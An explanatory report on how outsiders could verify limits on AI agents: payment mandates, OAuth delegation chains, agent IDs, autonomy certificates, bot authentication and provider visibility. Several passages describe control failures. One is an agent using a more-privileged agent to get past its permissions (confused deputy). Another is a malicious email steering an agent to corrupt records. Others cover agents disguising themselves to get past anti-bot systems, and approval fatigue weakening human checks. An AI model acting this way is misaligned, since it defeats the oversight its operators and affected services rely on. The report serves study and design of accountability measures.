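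In either case the firm chooses the limit, and the payment company normally has no reason to object if the firm later asks for a limit of $5,000. The change would be known to the issuer but not to the public.

### Can anyone confirm the human approval?

The firm's other spending rule requires a person to approve any purchase above $100. An ordinary card record can't show whether a person approved a purchase, but the newer designs can let a payment company check.

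Under AP2, the firm could sign a standing mandate that lets the agent pay up to $100 on its own. If the agent then signs a $140 payment itself, the credential provider rejects it. The agent has to ask a person to look at the final order and approve that exact amount. The credential provider can tell whether a person approved a payment because the person signs with their own credential, while the agent signs with its own key.

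An issuer could do something similar without AP2 by using the bank's app to ask the cardholder to confirm every charge above $100. It would need to know which cards the firm's agents use. It would then have its own record of when somebody confirmed the $140 charge.

The value of this evidence depends on who controls the approval screen. If the screen is in a bank's app or a phone's wallet, a company outside the firm can vouch that it asked someone for approval. AP2 also lets the agent's provider show the screen in its own app and sign the mandate with its own key. If a firm built its own agent, it could be that provider, and payment companies that accepted its signature would be relying on the firm's own claim that a person had approved. One company may also play every role in the protocol.

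The FIDO Alliance says Verifiable Intent requires a biometric step, such as a fingerprint, before an agent can complete a purchase. In the autonomous mode, the customer takes that step when setting the conditions, so a fingerprint given in the morning can authorise an evening purchase the customer has never seen. Only the immediate mode gives evidence that someone approved the final price.

Even then, the payment company doesn't know whether the right person approved. It can recognise the cardholder, but the firm's rules may require a manager's approval. Blackburn and colleagues argue that outsiders usually can't verify someone's current authority within an organisation, and propose tying each approval to one exact transaction and to a record of who may approve it. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, which promotes a rival to AP2, criticises AP2 for not recording the policy behind a payment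 or who approved the mandate. AP2 version 0.2 does include signed mandates and receipts for use in disputes, so BIAN is wrong to add that disputes have no evidence. But a payment company can't tell from a mandate with a $200 maximum that the firm's own policy required approval at $100.

A signature does not show that the person thought about the purchase. A bank can confirm that someone approved the $140 charge on the registered phone, and it could record that the approval came two seconds after the request appeared, but it could not tell whether that person had read the request. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed admitted that they often approved some agent actions without close review.

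## What do login and permission systems say about an agent's authority?

An agent usually makes no payment when it reads a customer database or sends an email, so payment companies have no record of the action. But the agent needs a credential that the database or email service accepts, and the issuer's record of that credential can show part of the agent's authority.

### How software gets permission to use a service

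Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. An employee's password is enough for authentication. Authorisation depends on rules, for example that sales staff may edit customer records but only managers may export them.

Many online services authorise outside software through OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without telling it their password. Suppose that Maria, who works in sales at the firm with four limits, wants an agent to find customers with overdue bills and update their records. The records are held by another company, which sells customer-management software. OAuth would work roughly like this:

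1. The agent's software sends Maria to an authorisation server, the system that issues permissions. She logs in there, so the agent never sees her password.
2. The server shows her the scopes that the agent has requested. A scope is a named permission, such as "read customer records".
3. Maria agrees, and the server issues an access token to the agent.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request. The service checks who issued it, whether it has expired and whether its scope covers the request, and refuses if any check fails.

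Access tokens often last an hour or less. The server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the agent's software get new access tokens without asking Maria again. She can revoke the permission before it expires.

Many programmers use an API key instead, a fixed string that a service accepts from anyone who has it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such keys give broad access and don't prove who is using them. People also leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. A thief can also use a stolen ordinary access token until it expires. NIST recommends a newer method that ties the token to a key held by the agent's software, as AP2 does with mandates.

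### When an agent borrows its user's login

Maria could skip these steps by giving the agent her password, or by running it on her laptop under her own account. The agent could then do everything she can do. If she can delete records, so can the agent, even if she told it only to read them. The service could not restrict or block the agent without doing the same to Maria.

The service's records would not help an investigator either. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that logs in today's systems often don't distinguish an agent's action from its user's. South edited the paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that develops login standards. If the firm claimed that its agents never delete anything, a log full of deletions by "Maria" could neither support nor disprove the claim.

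Many organisations seem to give agents shared or borrowed credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The rest use shared API keys (45.6%) or credentials inherited from people. These figures come from an industry source, so they are better evidence that the practice is widespread than of exactly how widespread it is. A shared key does at least distinguish a firm's software from its staff.

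Few people in the field defend running agents without distinct identities. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper, states that organisations must give agents their own identities, and NIST reports that businesses and identity vendors agree. The practice persists because it is convenient. An agent can ask for a password halfway through a task using a feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, though MCP's rules warn against using the feature for sensitive information.

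### A token that names both the user and the agent

South recommends that agents act "on behalf of" their users, with a credential that identifies both. The firm's login server might issue this token to Maria's agent:

```json
{
  "iss": "firm-login-server",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-agent-07" },
  "aud": "customer-records-service",
  "scope": "records.read records.edit",
  "iat": 1800000000,
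  "exp": 1800003600
}
```

| Field | What it means | In this token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The system that issued the token | The firm's own login server |
| `sub` (subject) | The person whose authority the agent is using | Maria |
| `act` (actor) | Who is acting for that person | Sales agent 07 |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token | The customer-records service |
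| `scope` | What the holder may do | Read and edit records, but not delete them |
| `iat` and `exp` (issued at, expires) | When the token starts and stops working, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 15 January 2027 |

Without the `act` field, the service could identify only Maria. The field lets the service record that sales agent 07 changed a record for her, and refuse a deletion by the agent while still allowing Maria to delete records herself.

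Like a payment mandate, the token is direct evidence of only part of the agent's delegated authority, because Maria's agent may hold a second token for the email system. The firm also supplies the agent's name, so the service cannot detect whether one agent instance or 50 are using the name "sales-agent-07".

The issuer signs the token with a secret key, which lets the service detect forgeries as long as nobody steals the key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and read US government email, taking more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

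### Passing part of the task to another agent

Maria's agent might ask a helper to find overdue bills. If the agent handed over its own token, the helper could edit records as well as read them, and the log would record the helper's actions under sales agent 07. It would be safer for the agent to go back to the login server and exchange its token for a narrower one.

| Who | Permitted actions | Until |
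|---|---|---|
| Maria | Read, edit, delete | The firm closes her account |
| Sales agent 07 | Read, edit | 09:00 |
| Helper | Read | 08:10 |

This is a short delegation chain, the sequence of grants from a principal to an agent and on to any agents it uses. Otsuka and colleagues state the rule for such chains as narrowing permissions at each step and never widening them. At a minimum, no step may add anything. If $P_k$ is the set of actions permitted at step $k$, and $t_k$ is the time at which that permission ends, the server should issue the next token only if

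$$P_{k+1} \subseteq P_k \quad \text{and} \quad t_{k+1} \le t_k.$$

If every issuer follows this rule, the last agent in the chain can do nothing that the first could not, however long the chain is. The condition on time is easy to overlook. If every new token instead lasted an hour from issue, sales agent 07 could obtain a token for its helper at 08:59, the helper could obtain one for another agent at 09:58, and permission that should have ended at 09:00 would last until 10:58.

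The helper's token can list the whole chain by placing sales agent 07 inside the helper's own `act` field. Under OAuth's token exchange standard, however, the earlier names are only for information. The service bases its decision on the current holder and the token's scope, so it relies on the login server to have narrowed the permission correctly.

Narrowing also does not limit the number of helpers. Sales agent 07 could obtain 1,000 read-only tokens without breaking the rule, because each would carry less authority than the agent has. Helpers using those tokens could together copy the customer database far faster than one agent could.

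### When one link cannot be checked

The method works best when one login server issues every token, because that server can compare each request with the original permission. South considers existing OAuth tools adequate for an agent that uses several tools inside one company, but not for chains that span companies. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no widely deployed standard verifies a longer chain.

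Suppose the helper belongs to a market-research company with its own login server and account at the customer-records service. The service will receive the research company's credential, which may not mention Maria or her agent. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control vendor Permit.io, describes this as common when one agent calls another that then calls a service. Permit.io has a product to sell, but Otsuka and colleagues identify the same gap.

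The missing link can let an agent exceed its limit without breaking into anything. If Maria's agent may only read records but the research company's agent may edit them, Maria's agent can ask the company's agent to edit one. The service accepts the request because the token is valid and has the right scope. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, because a program with more authority uses it on behalf of someone with less.

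The same gap can appear between an agent and its tools. With MCP, OAuth can protect an agent's connection to a tool server. The server then has to log in to the final service, such as the code-hosting site GitHub. In October 2025, South noted that MCP had not fully standardised this second login and that developers often built their own. What GitHub could learn about the agent would then depend on what each developer chose to pass on.

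Engineers are working on replacements. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a proposed standard that would carry information about the original permission along the chain and help ensure that the permission narrows at each step. But the basic questions were still open in late 2026. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Two IETF working groups and a separate session on tracing delegation took up the problem.

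### When revocation is slow

Suppose a malicious email tricks sales agent 07 into corrupting customer records at 08:05, and the firm's IT staff notice immediately. They can stop the login server from issuing the agent new tokens, but the agent already has one that is valid until 09:00. Many services check a token's signature and expiry themselves, without asking the issuer whether the token has been revoked, because asking would slow down each request. At ten edits a second, the agent could make 33,000 more changes in the remaining 55 minutes.

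Shorter-lived tokens reduce the damage. If each one lasted five minutes, the agent would have to return to the login server 12 times an hour, and the server could refuse each time. But every service the agent uses then depends on the login server being available. For long tasks, developers also have to arrange secure renewal, and South warns that renewal must not become a way to give agents more access than they need.

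Stopping one agent may not stop its helpers, because they hold their own tokens. South therefore argues that a firm should delete a compromised agent's identity as well as its current credentials, and notify every connected system of the deletion. Companies already close former employees' accounts this way, using a standard called SCIM, but its extension to agents was still experimental when South wrote. An outside service that doesn't receive or act on the notice can keep accepting the agent.

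On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens, written for federal agencies and cloud providers. They cover how long tokens should last, how to revoke them and how to prevent thieves from reusing them. According to Help Net Security's summary, the cloud provider must issue tokens securely and protect the signing keys, while the customer manages access policies and reviews permissions. A provider could therefore meet all its responsibilities under the guidelines even if its customer gave an agent permission to delete every record.

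### What has NIST proposed for agents?

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) tests security methods in its laboratories with commercial products and publishes guides to using them. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed such a project for agents. It would cover five areas:

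- telling agents apart from people
- deciding what agents may do
- linking each agent to the user who delegated authority to it
- recording its actions under its own identity
- tracking the prompts and data that influenced it

The paper leaves the hardest design choices as questions for the public. One is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. Another is whether an agent's identifying details should be permanent or last only for one task.

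Booth and colleagues would begin with agents inside organisations, such as office assistants, security tools and coding agents, because an organisation has more control over its own agents and the systems they use, and can see more of what they do. The initial project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, but later work could cover public-facing agents and agents run by individuals.

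That order makes sense for a laboratory, which can build both the agent and the system that admits it. But it postpones the case that matters most for checking another company's cap, in which an unknown agent arrives at, say, a bank. The bank cannot choose how the other company issues credentials or keeps logs.

The proposal received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session by one of the paper's co-authors. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. NIST has published a summary of the responses and has decided to look at consumer-facing agents as well.

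Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing identity standards or replace them, and according to Galluzzo, more of them preferred to adapt. Otsuka and colleagues argue instead that agents need identity systems designed from first principles, partly because a credential that shows what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. This is a good reason not to trust an agent just because it has logged in. It is a weaker objection to using existing tokens to limit what an agent can do, because a service can refuse a deletion without predicting whether the agent will attempt one. Their case is stronger for long delegation chains, where existing standards leave a gap.

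On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that, under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions should go into a record that the agent cannot alter and that would show any tampering. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every principle.

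Outsiders would still depend on the firm's cooperation, because even a log that the agent cannot alter may be stored on the firm's servers, where the firm decides who can read it.

The practice guide is some way off. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* was still inviting comments and listed a draft project description as a future step. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

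### Who can see the permission?

In the example, Maria's firm runs the login server, which records every agent it registers, every token it issues and the rules it applies. The customer-records company sees only the tokens that agents present to it. If an agent uses a token only inside the firm, outside companies may never see it.

If the customer-records company instead runs the authorisation server for its own service, it has a record of each permission it granted, including ones that no agent has used yet. It can also decide which permissions are available. If it offers agents a "read" scope but no "delete" scope, the firm cannot give an agent permission to delete records there, except by letting the agent use a person's login. This limit applies only to that service.

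A firm may also rent its login system from a vendor such as Microsoft or Okta, which both sell products for managing agents' identities. The vendor's servers may then hold the firm's records for many services, so the vendor could be a better source than any single service. But the vendor works for the firm, and outsiders would need the firm's consent or a legal order to see the records.

Firms can also pass on less information than they hold. South describes a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and the services they use, that converts a detailed token into the plain API key that an older service expects. The firm's own log can still show which agent acted and for whom, but the outside service receives only the key. This is a practical way to connect old systems, but it removes the details an outsider would need.

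### Which caps can a token express?

| Cap on | In a standard access token? | What else an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data and systems | Yes, through scope and audience | The agent's other tokens |
| Running time | Only how long access lasts | A record of renewals, or of when the agent started and stopped |
| Passing authority to other agents | Partly, if the token names each agent | Proof that every issuer narrowed the permission |
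| Number of agents | No | A separate identity for each agent instance, and a count of them |
| Action without approval | Usually not | A record from whoever asked the person |
| Money | Usually not | An added spending condition, or a payment mandate |
| Total activity across services | No | Records combined from all the services |

Some OAuth extensions fill part of the gap. One, Rich Authorization Requests, can describe a permission in more detail than a short scope name. A firm could use it to let an agent edit one customer's record instead of all of them. The extra conditions have no effect unless the service interprets and applies them.

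For human approval, South suggests Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). When an action falls outside the agent's existing permission, the agent sends a request to the authorisation server, which sends a description of the action to the user's phone for approval. The agent can continue with other work until the user answers. The server then has a record that somebody approved, but if the firm runs the server, the record is again the firm's own.

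Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep up with the number of requests agents make. NIST compares the danger of too many requests to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one to make them stop. An agent that constantly asks for permission could lead people to approve requests for the same reason, even if nobody intended it. Asking only about consequential actions would make each answer more meaningful, but someone has to decide in advance which actions those are.

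An outside service can test the firm's promise that credentials expire after 24 hours more directly than its other three limits, by comparing the issue and expiry times in each token it receives. A single token valid for a week would show that the promise is false. Tokens that all last 24 hours are weaker evidence that it is true, because the firm may be giving its agents longer-lasting ones for other services. They also don't show that any agent stops after a day, because the firm's software can keep renewing them.

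## Can an agent identifier show who is answerable and how much autonomy was granted?

An access token usually works at one service, so it can't show that the agent editing customer records at one company is the same one sending thousands of emails through another. An agent identifier could show this if the agent presented the same identifier to both companies. It could also link the agent to its helpers and to the firm that answers for them, and in principle it could state how much autonomy the firm has granted.

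Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, set out a basic design. Their ID contains a unique identifier for one agent instance, plus attributes, which can be any information about that instance. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which picks out one particular plane and leads an inspector to its maintenance history. An ID can contain several layers of information:

| Layer | Example | What an online shop learns |
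|---|---|---|
| Label | "AI agent" | Software is placing the order |
| Unique number | `purchasing-assistant:000417` | Which instance it is, and whether it has visited before |
| Legal identity | "Operated by Example Ltd" | Whom to contact, bill or sue |
| Certificate | "Authorised to act at level 4 at most" | What the certificate's issuer claims about the agent |

The unique number follows a format that Chan and colleagues suggest. All copies of the system share the part before the colon, and each instance has its own part after it. Chan and colleagues also recommend small trials, mainly where agents make payments or contact people, and want services to stay open to agents without IDs.

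### Following an agent across services

A name like "sales-agent-07" is only useful inside the firm that chose it, because another firm may use the same name. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) therefore distinguishes local identifiers from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If the firm's login server can match an agent's global identifier to its local one, it can confirm to an outsider that the agent exists.

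Chan and colleagues use a phone scam to illustrate how such links could work. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent starts several helpers at different AI companies. Each helper gives its ID to the phone company, which stores it with the record of the call. The ID names the AI company running the helper and links to the original agent's ID. When victims complain, the police can follow the links to the original agent and ask its deployer who the user is.

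The police could also trace internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues accept that IDs might only save time in this case. The scammer could avoid IDs by picking an AI company that doesn't issue them, unless the phone company refused to connect agents without IDs.

The links between instances are easy to break. An AI company can issue a new ID when a user clicks "new chat", but it may not notice when the user copies the text of one chat into another. It also can't see when a user combines the output of two instances in a third system on their own computer.

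This limits what IDs can show about the firm that promises to run no more than 20 agents. An online service that sees 21 of the firm's IDs in use at once has good evidence of a breach, provided each belongs to a separate instance. If it sees only 20, the firm may still be running any number of other agents without IDs.

### Checking that an ID is genuine

An agent could simply copy another agent's ID, so the shop needs a way to check it. Chan and colleagues list four conditions for relying on an ID:

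- Nobody altered it on the way.
- The person or company named as its author wrote it.
- It belongs to the agent presenting it.
- The shop trusts the author.

Existing security methods can handle most of this. Encryption protects the ID in transit, and a digital signature shows who wrote it. The author can also bind the ID to the agent's messages, so another agent cannot reuse it. But the shop cannot use these methods to determine whether to trust the author, and even an honest author can get the facts wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, the document that describes its properties and risks.

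People who run their own agents don't have an AI company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that an automated service could issue one, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. They also warn that people could lend their IDs, or use them to buy something for an agent when the shop would have refused to sell it to the agent directly, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager.

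### Who answers for the agent?

In their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. A car's number plate similarly links to a person through a registry without displaying their name. To protect some of the privacy of an agent's user, a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only when needed, for example in a lawsuit.

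Ordinary logins can sometimes show who is answerable for an agent. A bank has to verify its customers, so it can attribute an agent's payments to a real person or company, but many other services know only a username. Chan and colleagues add that no comparable system exists for agents that deal directly with each other, or for other parties that may share responsibility, such as an insurer.

Financial firms and regulators use a 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), to identify companies. A public database links each code to the company's name and address. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the LEI, also supports a digital version called the verifiable LEI (vLEI). A company can use it to prove its identity online and issue signed credentials to people who represent it.

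If a firm used a vLEI, the digital credential version of its Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), to sign its agents' IDs, a shop could check which company was behind an agent. But the LEI code identifies only the company, and the LEI database doesn't list what the company allows its agents to do. A newly created shell company can also have a valid code.

Knowing the company's name also doesn't settle whether it is liable. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The shop would know whom to sue but would have to rely on general law.

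### Could a certificate state the agent's autonomy?

Chan et al. and Feng et al. propose autonomy certificates that would show outsiders how much autonomy an agent is allowed. On Feng et al.'s scale, a level 4 certificate would mean that a person still has to approve consequential actions.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit that tests AI models, such as METR, or a company. Different issuers would have to use the same scale, or "level 3" could mean different things on two certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has pointed out that organisations still lack a common vocabulary for agents' autonomy.

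The developer's evidence would take the form of an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent operates at the stated level and no higher. Feng and colleagues also sketch one way to measure the level:

1. Testers give the agent a set of tasks without any human help. If it reaches the required score, it is at level 5.
2. If it fails, they repeat the tasks with a person who can approve or reject actions, as at level 4.
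3. If it still fails, they keep adding help, such as advice and then shared work, until it passes. The help it needed determines its level.

This test measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much freedom its deployer allows. A weak agent that succeeds only with regular advice might be rated level 3, but a firm could still leave it running unattended overnight. A more capable agent might be rated level 4 because its software always stops for approval, but that rating would be wrong once someone turned off the approval step. To certify an agent's authority, the issuer would need to check the deployer's settings and who can change them.

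Settings also differ between customers of the same product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, reports that HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but customers can change this, and agents that start automatically can work without approval. A certificate for the whole product would have to state the highest level of autonomy that any customer could choose, so it would reveal little about how much a particular customer had granted.

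The certificate must also belong to the agent that is running. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of a model, of a configured agent and of a running program. SPIFFE, a widely used standard, can give each running program a short-lived credential after checking some of its properties. The credential shows that a trusted program is running, but not what it will do next.

An issuer could go further by putting a digital fingerprint of the agent's prompt, tools and permission settings in the certificate, so that any later change to them would produce a different fingerprint. But someone has to take the fingerprint from the live system, and if the deployer does it, outsiders must again rely on the deployer. Otsuka and colleagues add that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies, and that enforcing uniqueness requires tying each instance to particular hardware.

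An agent with new tools or a new environment would need a renewed certificate, though Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor updates. The issuer should also revoke the certificate if someone loosens the approval settings or the agent acts without a required approval, but it may not find out. A one-day certificate would limit the harm from an undetected change, but only if the issuer rechecked the settings before each renewal.

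Some caps would be easier to certify because an outside company already enforces them. A bank could sign a statement that an agent's card has a $500 daily spending limit. It would not need to test the agent first, but the statement would cover only that card.

### The warning from website seals

Websites have used similar certificates. TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, sold seals that sites displayed to show they followed its privacy standards. Chan and colleagues cite it as an example of what could go wrong with certificates for agents.

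Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seals identified better sites. Adverse selection occurs when the people or firms with the worst hidden qualities are the most eager to take up an offer, as when bad drivers buy more insurance. A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it:

$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy}).$$

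Edelman took roughly half a million popular websites from a large US internet provider's list and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
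| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. In terms of the formula, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The result held when Edelman allowed for a site's traffic and type. It also held among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, so complicated sites having more ways to fail the tests doesn't fully explain it.

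Edelman blames lax checking by TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The Better Business Bureau's rival seal, BBBOnLine, involved closer checks. Its members did better than other sites, but with only three bad sites in the sample, the difference was not statistically significant. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

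The study has weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also didn't test whether sites followed TRUSTe's rules, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. When an earlier version appeared, TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. This suggests TRUSTe did some checking, but it doesn't explain why certified sites did worse.

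Autonomy certificates could fail in the same way. If an issuer relied on what firms reported, a low-autonomy certificate would be most valuable to a firm whose agents ran without supervision. The failure would also be harder to detect, because Edelman could use a company's outside tests of websites, but no visitor can test whether a firm's staff approve its agents' purchases.

### What agents can present in late 2026

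The most developed system for identifying agents on the web is Web Bot Auth, which uses signed requests, as Visa does for shopping agents. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current version, a September 2026 draft from an IETF working group. It works like this:

1. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the web address.
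3. The website fetches the public keys from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can recognise the address on later visits, and can limit or block its requests.

This is a clear improvement on the user agent string, a line of text that identifies the software but that anyone can fake. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, write that a valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft doesn't cover authorisation or delegation.

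The system is also meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A provider with a bad reputation can start again with a new web address. If a provider signs for all its customers with the same key, websites cannot tell those customers' agents apart.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes adding a "card" that describes the agent. The card can give a name, a contact address, the purpose of the visits and the expected number of requests per second. It can also state whether a user triggered the request or the software is scanning websites by itself, which is the closest it comes to describing autonomy. It has no field for spending, running time or human approval.

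Providers fill in their own cards, and nearly every field is optional. Under this proposal, an early draft from June 2026, a registry is a list of links to cards, so being listed does not mean that anyone has checked the card. People could register new fields, including one for autonomy level, but the level would still be the provider's own claim.

A website can also limit agents without identifying them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let websites admit the traffic they want and cap its rate without tying a request to a particular sender. This would suit a website that only wants to avoid being overloaded, but it would not show which firm had sent the agent or what else the agent was allowed to do.

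### How many agents identify themselves?

Most prominent agents gave websites no documented way to verify them at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found the following among their 30 agents:

| Practice | Agents |
|---|---|
| Publishes a stable user agent string and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Explicitly uses a Chrome-like user agent string and a home or local internet address | 6 |
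| Signs its requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

These figures come from public documents and correspondence with developers, not from tests of the agents. Developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Some agents may therefore identify themselves even if their documentation doesn't mention it. The figures also don't measure how much traffic each agent generates.

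Some developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because websites may block agents that identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues note that Browser Use advertises an agent that gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human." Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is just like a human assistant. Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking bots, has also accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around blocks.

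An agent can pass as a person without lying. Many agents use the same browser software as people, so *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that websites cannot tell them from human visitors by internet address and user agent string. Because some of these agents do not identify themselves, the paper considers voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective against them.

Even an accurate label may not name the company an investigator needs to find. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique markers on test websites to trace which visitors supplied content to AI chatbots. Bravebot, the crawler of a separate search company, had collected the content that reached Anthropic's Claude. Other chatbots' visits came under generic names. The study covers only chatbots that retrieve web pages, but agents that buy things or change records through an intermediary could leave the same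 kind of trail.

None of these studies measures what share of all agent traffic is undeclared or falsely labelled. That share would be hard to measure, because websites count well-disguised agents as people. Researchers are developing ways to recognise agents from technical traces instead of the labels agents give themselves, including the "fingerprinting" tools in FP-Agent and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026). A reliable fingerprint could reveal that a visitor was ChatGPT Agent, but not how much its user had authorised it to spend.

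No identifier described here lets a stranger verify a limit on an agent's autonomy. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent presents a shop with a signed request, a card and a credential based on the company's vLEI. The shop can confirm the web address and the company, and it can read what the provider claims about the agent. It would still need evidence from a bank or a payment mandate to check the $500 spending limit, and it would have no independent evidence of how many other agents the firm is running.

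## What can cloud and model providers see of their customers' agents?

The companies that supply the computers and models for a firm's agents can see more of those agents than an online shop can, since the shop can't count them from the identifiers they present. An agent needs a computer to run its software, a system to start it, stop it and connect it to tools, and a language model to choose its next step. A firm can get all of this from one company, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell computing power, managed services for running agents, and access to models. It can also use three suppliers that share no records with one another.

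### What each supplier sees by default

A cloud provider knows who holds each account, what computing they rent and for how long, because it has to bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulate AI, says that providers also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their machines working properly. Some also record how heavily each chip is used. A customer can give a false name but can hardly falsify the hours it rented. The provider normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data.

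A managed agent service starts agents for the customer and connects them to tools. It can record when each agent instance starts and stops, which identity it uses, and which tools it calls through the service. If an agent contacts a tool directly, the service may detect only a network connection.

Whenever an agent needs a decision from the model, the customer's software sends the model provider text containing the deployer's instructions, the history of the task and descriptions of the available tools. The model may answer with a tool call, a request for the software to do something, such as delete a file. The customer's software then carries out or rejects the request.

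Model providers receive the prompts that firms give their agents, which is evidence that banks and shops lack. If a prompt tells an agent never to spend more than $500 a day, the provider receives that instruction but not the permission settings, which determine what happens if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

| | Rented computers | Managed agent service | Model over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
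| Account holder and bills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computing volume | Machines, chips and hours | Running time of each instance | Amount of text processed |
| Permission changes | Those in the cloud account | Those in the cloud account and the service | Those affecting its own keys |
| Tool calls | No | Those that go through the service | Those the model requests |
| Model inputs and outputs | No | Depends on the setup | Yes |
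| What can narrow the view | Encryption | Tools the agent contacts directly | No-logging terms, or an intermediary |

### How contracts and encryption narrow the view

Providers do not always keep the information they handle. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some offered business customers no-logging terms, under which they did not store customers' prompts or the model's responses. Google still kept the text for 72 hours under its version of these terms.

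Some of these offers let the provider scan incoming requests for abuse. No-logging terms therefore restrict a provider's ability to reveal what an agent did more than its ability to enforce a limit. For example, a provider could cap an agent at 1,000 tool calls a day by keeping only a running count, but it would have no text to show a regulator who asked about the agent a month later.

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, so the company that owns the machine cannot read it. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that, with more development, the same technology could let customers prove something about their software, such as which model it runs, without disclosing the rest.

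What a provider can see also depends on the commercial arrangement. If a firm uses a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may never receive the firm's requests. A company that supplies the computers, the agent service and the model could combine its records of all three, but only if its contracts and privacy law allowed it.

### A policy for the 20-agent firm

Cloud accounts have three main tools for expressing limits. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program uses while working. A quota limits what the account may use at once, such as the number of processors. A budget alert is a message sent when charges reach a chosen amount.

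Suppose the firm with four limits runs each agent on its own small machine with two processors. In simplified form, its policy might be:

```yaml
role: purchasing-agent
  allow: read product list, start a payment session
  deny: create machines, edit roles, change quotas or budgets
  credentials expire after: 24 hours
quota: 40 processors in use at once
budget: $60 a day for cloud charges
  at $45: email the finance manager
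  at $60: block new machines
```

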